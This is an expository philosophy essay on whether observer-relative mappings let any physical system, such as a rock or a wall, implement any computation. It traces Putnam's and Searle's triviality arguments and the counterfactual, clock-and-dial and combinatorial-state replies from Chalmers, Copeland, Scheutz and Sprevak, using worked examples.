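# Observer-relative computation and over-permissive theories of consciousness

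## What is the objection, and what does it assume?

Computational functionalism is the view that the computation a system carries out determines its conscious states, whatever the system is made of. A system is conscious in the sense meant here, called phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a toothache is conscious in this sense, and a teaspoon presumably isn't. On the functionalist view, the person has the toothache because their neurons carry out a certain computation, and a silicon machine that carried out the same computation would have the same toothache.

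Critics argue that if an observer may freely choose which physical states stand for which computational states, the observer can find almost any computation in almost any object. If they are right, computational functionalism implies either that rocks are conscious or that consciousness depends on who is looking. A theory that makes rocks conscious is over-permissive, meaning that it implies consciousness in far more systems than there is reason to accept. The dispute is about how an abstract computation relates to the physical system that performs it. Most discussion of minds and programs takes this relation for granted.

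### Computation in a physical system

The simplest kind of electronic adder is a box with two input wires and two output wires, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. Engineers read anything under 5 volts as the digit 0 and anything over 5 as the digit 1, and they read the two output wires together as a two-digit binary number. Read this way, the output is the sum of the two inputs. If both inputs are high, the outputs are high and low, which engineers read as 10, binary for two. If only one input is high, they read the outputs as 01, and if neither is high, as 00.

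The device contains only voltages, not numbers. To get digits, we need a rule that assigns voltages to them. A mapping is a rule of this kind, which takes physical states to the states of an abstract computation. Philosophers say that a physical system implements an abstract computation when it really does carry it out. The dispute is about whether implementing a computation takes anything more than a mapping, and if so, what.

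Much of the literature uses an example even simpler than addition. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of undivided states and a rule that fixes which state follows each one. Suppose an automaton has just two states, A and B, and each follows the other. Started in A, it runs ABABAB and so on. The indicator lamp on a car implements this automaton, with "lit" for A and "dark" for B. Other automata also take inputs, like a lamp that changes only when somebody presses a button, but an automaton without inputs is enough to raise the objection.

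The simple mapping account is the least demanding theory of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives it two conditions. First, some mapping must take the system's physical states to the states of the computation. Second, whenever the system is in a physical state that maps onto one computational state, it must go on to a physical state that maps onto the next. A physical object has vastly more states than an automaton, so the mapping has to group many physical states together, as engineers group together all voltages above 5 volts. Neither condition limits how the mapping groups them.

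The encyclopedia's example shows how little this requires. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock has run through 0101. On the simple mapping account, it has therefore implemented the same two-state automaton as the indicator lamp.

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defends an account with this result, arguing that it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation and so places no restriction in advance on what sort of thing can compute. Functionalists wanted this neutrality because it allows a human, a Martian and a robot to share a mental state despite having nothing in common physically, but unfortunately it also means that the rock counts as computing.

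The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the simple mapping account in papers Hilary Putnam published in 1960 and 1967, when he was developing functionalism as a rival to the view that mental states are brain states. His best-known argument for functionalism was that creatures with very different nervous systems, such as mammals and molluscs, seem able to share a mental state. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss raised an early doubt by suggesting that a pail of water in the sun contains so much microscopic activity that, under a suitable grouping of its states, it might briefly run a human being's program. By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism himself. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he gave what he took to be a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, and he concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation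 for a theory of mind. At about the same time, John Searle was arguing that the wall behind him implemented a word processor.

### The argument

Nobody thinks a rock has a mind just because it implements a blinking lamp. The argument that rocks are conscious also needs the computational sufficiency thesis, the claim that anything carrying out certain computations has a mind. Chalmers named the thesis in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. Egan points out that Chalmers pairs it with a separate thesis, that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. A psychologist could accept the second thesis without the first, explaining a person's arithmetic by the algorithm their brain runs while doubting that running an algorithm is ever enough for having a mind.

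Computational functionalists about consciousness do not have this freedom. If computation determines experience, and some human being is conscious, then anything that performs exactly the same computations is conscious too. In the objection below, C stands for whatever computation is supposed to be enough for consciousness.

1. Any system that implements C is conscious. (The computational sufficiency thesis, applied to consciousness.)
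2. A system implements C whenever some mapping matches its actual sequence of states to C's. (The simple mapping account.)
3. For almost any physical system, rocks included, there is such a mapping.
4. So either almost every physical system is conscious, or a system is conscious only relative to an interpreter who adopts the mapping.
5. Rocks are not conscious, and whether something is conscious does not depend on an interpreter.
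6. So no computation is enough for consciousness, and premise 1 is false.

Taken literally, the first three premises imply only that rocks are conscious. The mapping exists as a mathematical object whether or not anybody writes it down, so the rock implements C without an interpreter. Interpreters become relevant when a functionalist tries to resist this conclusion by holding that a mapping counts only when somebody uses it. On this view, the adder adds because people read its outputs as digits, and the rock is not conscious because nobody interprets it. But the rock would then become conscious as soon as someone interpreted it, and would stop being conscious when they stopped interpreting it.

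Authors emphasize different parts of the objection. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that if Putnam's result were correct, we would have to either accept an extreme panpsychism, with minds practically everywhere, or give up the sufficiency thesis. Schweizer presents the objection as a reductio about a bucket of water and makes its tacit premise, the sufficiency thesis, explicit. He notes that without this premise, the bucket may share the formal architecture of a human mind and nothing disastrous follows. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, focus on the role of the interpreter, arguing that consciousness becomes observer-relative if any freely chosen mapping will do. They grant that the objection defeats a functionalism that requires only formal matching, but deny that it defeats versions that require more.

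A functionalist might reject premise 1 by saying that experience depends on all of a system's computations together, so no single computation is enough. But if the rock and the brain each implement every computation, then they implement the same ones, and the theory can't explain why only the brain is conscious.

Most published replies reject premise 2, the simple mapping account, and add a condition on implementation. Some require the mapping to cover what the system would have done in other circumstances, while others require it to respect the system's division into parts or not to be too contrived. If a condition of this kind can be defended, the rock no longer qualifies, and premise 3 fails along with premise 2. Schweizer instead keeps the liberal account of implementation and rejects the sufficiency thesis. His position still allows a computational science of cognition, but denies that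 computation guarantees mentality.

One half of premise 5 is more disputed than the other. Some theorists of consciousness accept experience in very simple systems and do not regard a long list of conscious things as a refutation, but hardly anyone is willing to say that experience depends on an interpreter. Alexander Lerchner, whose 2026 version of the objection Ma and Kanai discuss at length, endorses the conclusion and also argues that computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot produce it, since computation needs an experiencing agent to turn continuous physical states into symbols.

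### Three claims about how much computes

Discussions of the objection often slide between three claims of very different strength.

Putnam and Searle defend the claim that every system implements every computation, and premise 3 needs something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim unlimited pancomputationalism and also gives a weaker version, on which every sufficiently complex system implements a large number of non-equivalent computations. The weaker version serves the objection equally well, provided that C is one of those computations.

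Chalmers rejects Putnam's conclusion but accepts that every system implements some computation. In his example, which Shagrir repeats in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, a rock implements an automaton with a single state that it never leaves. No functionalist thinks that implementing a one-state automaton is enough for pain, so the claim doesn't threaten the sufficiency thesis. A milder worry is that "it computes" no longer distinguishes laptops from rocks. Defenders of the claim answer that the interesting differences lie in which computations a thing implements.

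*One system implements several computations.* If we reverse how we read the adder, so that voltages under 5 count as 1 and voltages over 5 count as 0, the same wiring computes a different function. Two low inputs now read as 1 and 1, and the two low outputs read as 11, which is binary for three. Two high inputs read as 0 and 0, and the outputs read as 01, which is one. The answer is always one more than the sum of the inputs. Engineers have no use for this reading, but it fits the device's behavior as reliably as the ordinary one does, and both readings use the same 5-volt threshold.

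Refuting Putnam's theorem would not settle the last of the three claims. People may treat a refutation as settling everything because the theorem, if it held, would make all three true. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few physical systems implement a computation complex enough to be a candidate for a mind. But he argues that someone could build a system that implements two such computations at once, and that on the sufficiency thesis this system might have two minds. His argument doesn't depend on rocks being conscious, so a condition on implementation that excludes rocks may not help answer it.

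### Money, mass and pain

The second half of premise 5, that consciousness does not depend on an interpreter, rests on a distinction between properties that are observer-relative and properties that are not. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment. If everyone stopped accepting it, it would no longer be money, even though the paper and ink were unchanged. Being money is observer-relative because it holds only under an interpretation that someone supplies. The note's mass, however, would be the same if there were no people.

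Computing devices have both observer-relative and observer-independent properties. Ma and Kanai observe that calling a transistor's high voltage "1" is a convention, and engineers set the threshold for "high". Once they have set it, whether that voltage opens a gate or drives the next transistor depends on the device. Their defence of functionalism depends on identifying computation with these physical effects rather than with the labels.

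Searle holds that computation, like money, is observer-relative. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he takes programs to be purely formal and minds to have content of their own, and infers that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind. Preston separates Searle's argument about walls from a further one: computation is defined in terms of syntax, and syntax is observer-relative, so computation is too, whereas the content of a mental state is not. Searle thought this second argument the more fundamental. Restricting what counts as computing would not answer it, since money is observer-relative even though most things are not money. A functionalist might find a condition that stops rocks from computing anything of interest, but would still have to show that brains and machines perform the remaining computations independently of anyone's interpretation.

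Most people would say that experience, like mass, does not depend on an observer. A person in pain is in pain whether or not anyone interprets them that way. If an anaesthetic fails and a paralysed patient feels the incision, everyone in the room can believe the patient is unconscious and be wrong. A whole society could not be wrong in the same way about whether its banknotes are money. The observer-relative view may also lead to a regress, at least if interpreting takes a conscious mind, because each interpreter would need another interpreter.

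Schweizer rejects an assumption that he thinks Searle and the defenders of the sufficiency thesis share, that being a mind is an intrinsic property of certain arrangements of matter. He considers this a leftover from Descartes. He argues that being a cognitive system is a matter of degree, like being a brain or a tectonic plate, with no sharp line between the amoeba and the ape. This is plausible for cognition if cognition is a loose collection of capacities, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim about pain. A tectonic plate has vague boundaries, but it moves regardless of how anyone interprets it. Also, the capacities Schweizer has in mind, such as using language and planning, can be observed in behaviour, while the paralysed patient's pain cannot.

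## How can a rock be said to run any program?

Matching the warming rock to the indicator lamp involves only one object and one very simple automaton. Putnam's proof in *Representation and Reality*, which is only a few pages long, covers every ordinary object and every finite-state automaton. It starts with automata that have no inputs or outputs.

### From 12:00 to 12:07

Between 12:00 and 12:07, any rock passes through a series of maximal states, each of which is its total physical condition at a moment, specified in perfect detail. Putnam's main premise, which he calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings act on, is never in the same maximal state twice. His reason is that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every such system and keep changing it.

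The seven minutes can be divided into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the collection for the next minute, and so on up to s7. The rock counts as being in s1 whenever its maximal state is in the first collection.

Putnam uses the indicator lamp's automaton as his example, which runs through the states ABABABA in seven steps. To match this sequence, he defines two more physical states of the rock. The rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. He maps a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa, so on the simple mapping account it has implemented the automaton.

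The same construction works for any automaton. A simple traffic light cycles from red to green to amber and back to red. Starting from red, its first seven states are red, green, amber, red, green, amber, red. We can define the rock as being in "red" whenever it is in s1, s4 or s7, in "green" whenever it is in s2 or s5, and in "amber" whenever it is in s3 or s6. Under this definition, the rock also runs the traffic light during the same seven minutes.

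| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval begins | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |
| Countdown timer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The timer in the last row counts down from 3 and then stays at 0, so the automaton does not have to cycle. For any other automaton, we list the state it would be in at each step under s1, s2 and the rest, then group the columns that have the same entry. A program that takes a billion steps needs a billion intervals, each lasting less than half a microsecond.

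Putnam uses the time to pick out certain physical conditions of the rock, and those conditions make up state a. If someone could restore the rock next year to exactly the condition it was in at any moment in the first minute, it would be in state a again, whatever the time. Chalmers therefore considers it a misreading to object that "being in state a" only means "it is now an odd-numbered minute".

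### What comes from physics

The only fact from physics needed to match the sequence is that the rock's maximal state never recurs. If the rock were in the same maximal state at 12:02:30 and 12:03:30, that state would belong to both s3 and s4, so the mapping would assign it to both a and b. Chalmers doubts that the principle holds without exception, because influences from several sources might cancel out, but he grants it to Putnam. Even a proof limited to systems that never repeat a state would be troubling.

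Everything else is a matter of definition, because whoever makes the mapping chooses where to cut the period, which intervals to group together and what to call the groups. None of these choices depends on the rock's hardness, its chemistry or the arrangement of its parts. Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* illustrates this by replacing the rock with a counter that only counts up, which is equivalent for the purposes of the proof. If we map the odd counts to A and the even counts to B, the counter runs ABABAB.

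Putnam also tries to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who is told that the rock is in state a at a certain moment and what is happening at its boundary just then. This being could work out the rock's exact maximal state and, given the conditions at the boundary from then on, everything the rock would do next. Chalmers objects that what happens at the boundary in the second minute is part of what puts the rock in state b, so a being who is told about it has not derived b from a. The objection seems right, because if someone had hit the rock with a hammer at 12:01, something quite unlike b would have followed. But the simple mapping account requires only that b did follow a, so Putnam's result holds on that account even if the causal argument fails. Whether implementation also requires that b *would* have followed in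 other circumstances is a question about whether the account is correct.

### Inputs and outputs

Most programs respond to inputs, as a word processor responds to the keys a user presses and a person responds to what they see. Putnam recognises that we cannot label inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, since a rock has no keyboard, eyes or hands. For automata with inputs and outputs, he therefore argues only that any system with a given pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern. As before, he follows the system through its non-repeating internal states and maps each one to whatever state the automaton would have reached by then.

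This conclusion is weaker because it no longer implies that a rock runs a person's program, since rocks do not behave like people. But it would still be a serious problem. Chalmers describes two automata that both output zero whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime before it outputs zero. By Putnam's argument, anything that implements the first also implements the second, even if nothing in it tests for primes.

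Putnam concluded that functionalism, if it were correct, would imply behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is simply to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had presented their theory as an improvement on behaviourism because it took account of the processing between input and output. Defenders of the sufficiency thesis wanted the complexity of our internal organisation to explain why we have minds and rocks do not. Shagrir points out that if Putnam is right, rocks have that organisation too, and the only difference left is in the kinds of inputs and outputs that each can handle.

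Even that difference depends on what counts as an input. Shagrir notes that if an input is anything that plays a certain role in the automaton, we can treat inputs much like internal states, and the original proof extends to them more easily. We would then have to say that Bishop's example, a rock with a two marked on one part and a four on another, adds two and two. If inputs have to come through particular sense organs, the rock is excluded, but so are some people. Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and paralysed but plainly have minds. He suggests moving the boundary inward, so that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex counts as the input.

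Bishop also offers a way to restore the claim about the rock, which he illustrates with a machine of Alan Turing's. A wheel with three positions advances by one position every second unless a brake is on. If we don't know what the brake will do, a diagram of the machine has to branch at every step. But if we know that the brake was off for two seconds, on for two and off for two more, we know that a wheel starting from position 1 went through 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, 2. This sequence has no branches, so we can match it to the rock by mapping the rock's states s1 and s6 to position 1, s2 and s7 to position 2, and the other three to position 3.

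Bishop applies this to a robot that is supposed to be conscious for a certain period because of the program it runs. During that period, its sensors delivered a particular series of readings, and given those readings, the program went through a particular series of states. A rock can go through the same series of states under Putnam's mapping. So if the robot was conscious purely because it went through those computational states, the rock was conscious too. A functionalist can answer that the robot would have responded differently to different readings and the rock would not, but under the simple mapping account, this difference doesn't affect whether a system runs the program.

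### The pail and the wall

Hinckfuss described his pail of water in 1978, about ten years before Putnam's theorem, in the discussion of a paper at an Australasian philosophy conference. He thought that so much goes on in the water that some of it might briefly match a human being's program. Read this way, the example depends on how much is happening in the pail and on a great deal of luck. Putnam's theorem depends on neither, because he builds the mapping to fit whatever the object does, so even a still, cold pebble would work as well as the water.

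Searle is closer to Hinckfuss. In his 1990 lecture he said his wall was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running any program, including any that the brain runs. He offers no construction or proof, and unlike Putnam's argument about the rock, his depends on the object's size. The general principle in the lecture is that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) this becomes *any* sufficiently complex object, which is a much stronger claim, since the first version would be true even if only computers ran WordStar.

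Searle also claims that syntax, meaning the formal properties of symbols such as being a 0 or a 1, is observer-relative and not intrinsic to physics. This claim does not depend on the one about walls. He says in the lecture that tightening the definition of computation could probably block the result about walls, and he mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that would require causal relations among program states, or a mechanism that someone can program and control. He does not think such restrictions would make syntax intrinsic to physics.

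### Copeland's diagnosis of the wall

In *What is Computation?* (1996), Jack Copeland supplied the proof that Searle had left out, then explained what was wrong with it. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) describes both the proof and the objection. Copeland starts with a labelling scheme, which picks out certain parts of an object and gives a method for determining which label each part has at any given time. An object computes a function if some labelling scheme makes a formal description of a computer and its algorithm true of the object. Copeland then states what he calls Searle's Theorem: for any object with enough distinguishable parts, and for any such description, there is a labelling scheme that makes the description true of the object.

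To prove that the wall can be said to run WordStar, we run WordStar on a real computer and record what each of its registers, the small stores inside the processor, contains at each step. We then choose a part of the wall to stand for each register. We label the state of each part during the first interval with its register's contents at the first step, and do the same for every later interval. Under these labels, the wall goes through the same sequence of states as the computer.

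Copeland finds three faults in this labelling of the wall. All the computing took place in the real computer, and somebody wrote the labels afterwards from its record. The labels apply only to the interval that the record covers, so we can't use them to predict what the wall will compute next. And they don't support claims about what the wall would have done if, say, the user had pressed a different key. He therefore accepts only what he calls honest models, and he proposes two necessary conditions for honesty. The labelling must not be constructed after the fact, and it must support the right claims about what the machine would have done in other circumstances. He thinks either condition alone rules out the wall.

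Scheutz replies that a wall can meet both. He treats the wall's surface as where inputs arrive and its interior as where the internal states are, and he divides a stretch of time into an endless series of ever shorter intervals. He labels the interior's state in the first interval as the automaton's starting state. From then on, whatever states the wall is in, he counts the surface's state in each interval as the next character of the input and gives the interior's state in the following interval the label that the automaton's table requires.

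For example, suppose an automaton tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s, and the input is 101. The four successive states of the wall's interior get the labels "even", "odd", "odd" and "even". If the input had been 000, the same four states would all have been labeled "even".

Scheutz argues that he has not made this labelling after the fact, since he states the rule in advance for every possible input. This meets the letter of Copeland's first condition but answers the complaint behind it less well, because whoever applies the rule still has to look up each step in the automaton's table, and so does the computing for the wall. Scheutz's case on the second condition is weaker. He says the labelling exists only for a particular input string, so it makes no sense to ask what would have happened with another one, and the condition is "vacuously satisfied". He also doubts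 that the condition is reasonable, since a real PC stops behaving as it should in a strong magnetic field. But he concedes that there is no systematic relation between the inputs and the states of the surface, and in the example the wall, unlike a PC outside a magnetic field, can do exactly the same thing whether the input is 101 or 000. Copeland could fairly answer that Scheutz has avoided the second condition without meeting it.

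Scheutz concludes that Copeland's definition is too loose and that there is still no adequate theory of implementation. He takes this to be the real lesson of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, and does not think he has revived Searle's Theorem.

### Syntax and physics

None of this affects Searle's second claim, which he supports by comparing computers with carburettors. We can make a carburettor out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Yet philosophers do say that we could make a computer out of pigeons. Searle takes this to show that we define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, and that the physics matters only so far as it allows somebody to make that assignment. The user of an ordinary computer makes the assignment, but a brain has no user, so Searle thinks no fact about the brain by itself could make it a digital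 computer.

He allows that someone might discover events in his brain with the same structure as the text editor on his computer. But he thinks that saying the brain is *running* the editor makes a further claim. Similarly, we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way. In the lecture he holds that, given how we have defined computation, "there never could be any such facts of the matter". He is more cautious in a reply printed in The New York Review of Books, where he writes that nobody has yet given a clear sense to the question whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, and that he is not saying nobody could.

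The concession about patterns gives the functionalist a reply. They can let Searle keep the word "computation" and say that consciousness depends on the pattern, which is there whether or not anybody has noticed it. Searle answers that a physical state counts as computational only relative to a role we assign to it, even if we stop talking about 0s and 1s, and that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it is in. Neither answer is decisive against a functionalist who only wants the pattern and doesn't mind what we call it. But if every large wall contains the pattern that is supposed to make brains conscious, this functionalist's theory is no better off than before. So although Searle's second claim does not depend on the first, the most natural reply to the second works only if the first is false.

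### If a mapping is enough

The simple mapping account is less arbitrary than these results make it look. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer gives the example of a person who adds two and one by following a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper, making a new drawing of the machine's tape at each step. No drawing causes the next one, yet this is as clear a case of computation as one could expect to find. He argues that it counts as addition because the right states occurred in the right order. One might object that the person's understanding of the rules connects the drawings, while nothing comparable connects the rock's states, but the account as it stands does not require a connection.

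If we grant the account, Putnam's construction works. Any object whose maximal state never recurs implements every automaton without inputs. With Bishop's addition, it also goes through the states of any particular run of an automaton with inputs. The account doesn't specify how fast the object must do this. We can divide seven minutes into as many intervals as we like, so if a person's whole life is a series of computational states, the rock goes through that series between 12:00 and 12:07.

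The construction also applies to people. A human brain is an open system that never repeats its maximal state, so it too implements every one of these automata. Shagrir concludes that if implementing any one of the right automata is enough for a mind, he should have all possible minds at once. A person with a toothache would be running the computation for a toothache, the computation for having no toothache, and the computations for everyone else's experiences. On the simple mapping account, then, computational functionalism does not imply that this person has a toothache *rather than* some other experience. Some philosophers would accept that rocks are conscious, but accepting this does not solve the problem.

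## Do counterfactuals and internal structure block the mapping?

Under the simple mapping account, whether a system implements a computation depends only on what the system did. Chalmers replies to Putnam that it also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. He sets aside the more obvious objection, that Putnam's states a and b are contrived collections of unrelated conditions, because he doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The difference would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

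### What the rock would have done

On the simple mapping account, "if the rock is in state a, it goes to state b" describes only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers requires a "strong conditional": if the system *were* in state p, it *would* go to state q, however it came to be in p. He compares this requirement with the law of gravity. Two bodies attract each other whenever they have mass, and a pattern that held for only seven minutes because of unusual conditions would not be a law. Putnam's rock fails the requirement in two ways.

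The rock first fails the counterfactual requirement on the transitions it actually makes. Putnam's collections contain only the conditions the rock passed through in the actual weather, so a hammer blow at 12:01 or a passing cloud would have kept it out of b. Its transitions are unreliable because it is open to its surroundings, the same property Putnam relied on to show that its states never recur.

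The rock also fails to satisfy the automaton's rules for states that don't occur during the run. Suppose we add two states, "off" and "test", to the traffic light. When someone switches it on, it goes from "off" to "test" to red, then cycles as before. On an ordinary afternoon the light never enters "off" or "test", but its rules still determine what would follow each of them. Putnam's mapping gives the rock no physical state for either. We could assign them arbitrary states, such as the rock at 500 degrees for "off", but we would have no reason to think that a rock at 500 degrees would go on to whatever state we had picked for "test". Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with the observation behind this point. Putnam matched the rock to a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run, and many different automata can leave the same trace.

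Putnam had considered a different objection about counterfactuals. On David Lewis's theory of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a, and judging that requires deciding which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Putnam answered that similarity between possible worlds is even vaguer than the notion it is supposed to explain. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't depend on similarity, since they concern all situations in which the system is in state a, or perhaps most of them. The "most" leaves some vagueness, because even brains and computers stop following their rules if hit hard enough. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, accepts that some reliability condition is needed but expects what counts as reliable to vary with context.

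### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows in his 1996 paper that an object needs very little equipment to satisfy the strong conditionals. Philosophers widely believed in the 1990s that counterfactuals defeated the triviality arguments, and Sprevak notes that Chalmers at first said so too.

Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible settings that stays at whichever one it is put in. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. Radioactive decay might supply the clock, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Sprevak suggests putting a wristwatch inside any object that lacks them.

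With the dial at 1, we label the first clock reading with the automaton's starting state, and each later reading with the state the automaton would have reached by then. If some states have not appeared, we choose one of them, assign it to the first clock reading with the dial at 2, and label the later readings in the same way. We repeat this with new dial settings until every state has appeared. For the extended traffic light, two settings are enough.

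| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 (actual) | red | green | amber | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | off | test | red | green | amber |

"Red" now means any of three physical conditions: clock 1 or clock 4 with the dial at 1, or clock 3 with the dial at 2. From any cell, the clock moves the object one cell to the right, where the label is always the correct successor, including for "off" and "test". If the dial had been at 2 and the clock at 1, the object would have gone from "off" to "test" to red, regardless of clouds or passers-by. The last column has nothing to its right, so Chalmers lets the clock run forever, which he thinks many continuous systems can do.

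Putnam's result therefore holds almost unchanged for automata without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are the wrong kind for describing a mind. The states of such an automaton form a line that ends in a loop, or at best a few such lines that may join up. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through such a line. He thinks cognition requires at least the possibility of going more than one way, although he acknowledges Tim Maudlin's argument that possibilities a system never uses cannot affect its experience.

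### Inputs and a paper strip

When an automaton takes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states. Suppose a green light turns amber if a pedestrian has pressed a button and otherwise stays green. A clock moves to the same next reading whether or not anyone presses the button, so a clock and a dial are no longer enough. Putnam's more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs fails for the same reason. His mapping covers only the inputs that the system received.

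Chalmers again supplies the missing part himself, this time an input memory that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, suppose an automaton tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, and an object adds each input to the end of a paper strip. We label each strip with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. The strip 101 gets the label "even". If a 1 arrives, the strip becomes 1011, which we label "odd", and if a 0 arrives, it becomes 1010, which we label "even". All the strong conditionals are true, because each sequence of inputs produces a different strip and we can give each strip whatever label the automaton's rules require. If the automaton has states that no sequence of inputs would reach from its starting state, we can use a dial to map them, as before.

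This doesn't make rocks conscious, since they still don't produce the right outputs, but it leaves functionalism very close to behaviourism. Two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike so long as each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket. Chalmers's device that always outputs zero would also implement the automaton that tests for primes if it had a strip and a dial attached. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, but says we seem to be stuck with it.

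He adds an argument for the same conclusion that needs no equipment. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. If any structure beyond a simpler automaton that can produce a system's behaviour is irrelevant detail, then two systems that behave alike owe their mental states to the same simple automaton, and what goes on inside them makes no difference. A functionalist must either reject this principle or stop describing minds as finite-state automata.

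### Three lamps

Chalmers thinks the basic trouble with finite-state automata is that their states have no parts, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a vector, a list with one value for each component, and each component has its own rule that gives its next value from the current values of the components and any inputs.

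Suppose a system has three components, A, B and C, each a lamp that is lit (1) or dark (0). Every second, A takes the value B had, and B takes the value C had. C is lit if exactly one of A and B was lit, and dark otherwise. The system has eight possible states, written in the order ABC.

| Now | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 110 |

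Started at 001, the lamps go through 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100, then return to 001. If we treated each pattern as a single undivided state, a clock and a dial would be enough to implement the automaton. But Chalmers also requires that each component correspond to a distinct physical region, that the mapping assign values to each region's states separately, and that every combination of regional states cause the next combination given by the rules.

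To see what this adds, suppose a machine has three drums on a single rotating shaft instead of lamps. Each drum has seven positions, each painted with a 0 or a 1. Drum A reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 around its edge, B reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and C reads 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. As the shaft turns, the drums show the same sequence as the lamps. If we slide the shaft sideways, they show a second track painted only with 0s, so 000 is always followed by 000. The machine has three distinct parts and reliably produces all eight transitions.

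But drum A does not copy drum B. Suppose we uncouple the drums and set A and C to their first positions and B to its second. They now read 011, so the next state should be 111, but drum A turns to its second position, which reads 0. The drums meet the requirement only because the shaft prevents the combinations in which they would fail. Chalmers says that requiring the parts to be independently variable excludes false implementations, and the drums on their shaft cannot vary independently.

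The number of states doubles with each two-valued component, so ten components have 1,024 states and a hundred have about 10^30. A hundred real lamps could easily be wired to produce the correct next state from every one of these, because each lamp needs wires only to the lamps it depends on. If every lamp depends on two others, four conditionals describe each lamp and 400 describe them all, and those 400 imply the correct next state for each of the 10^30 states. A rock has no such wiring, and there is no other reason to expect so many conditionals to be true of it.

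Combinatorial-state automata give Chalmers a second way to account for people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. These automata can have a lot of structure even without inputs, so such people can have minds because of how the parts of their brains affect one another.

### Must the parts be in different places?

The whole defence depends on what counts as a part. Sprevak shows how easily we can redescribe a state made of parts as a state without them. We can code any list of values as a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes, so 101 becomes 2^1 × 3^0 × 5^1, or 10, and 011 becomes 15. An automaton that goes from 10 to 15 looks like an ordinary finite-state automaton, yet has the same states and transitions as the three lamps.

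We can also start with the undivided states and define the lamps from them. If a rock with a clock and a dial implements the eight undivided states, we can say that "lamp A is lit" whenever the rock is in a condition labelled 100, 101, 110 or 111. If we define B and C in the same way, the whole rock serves as all three lamps at once. Chalmers requires a separate region for each component to prevent this. Without some such condition, any system that implements a finite-state automaton would also implement the corresponding combinatorial-state automaton.

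Sprevak argues that different components need not occupy separate regions. Radio stations broadcast on different frequencies through the same space, and a computer could store components that way. Early computers stored data in mercury delay lines, as pulses that travelled through the same stretch of mercury at different times. Chalmers raises a similar case, in which a modern computer moves data around its memory and tracks it with a pointer. He suggests either a more flexible notion of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and the relation between that automaton and the simpler one is purely mathematical.

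Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. He divides an object into regions that touch one another. By Putnam's construction, each region implements any finite-state automaton, and if we may label freely what happens at the borders, each region also receives the right inputs from its neighbours. Together, he says, the regions implement any combinatorial-state automaton. He adds that it is not hard to make the transitions hold in the strong, counterfactual sense, but he does not show how, and the drums suggest that it is harder than he allows. Free labelling does not guarantee that if region B had been in a different state, something at the border would have changed and region A would have responded as the rules require.

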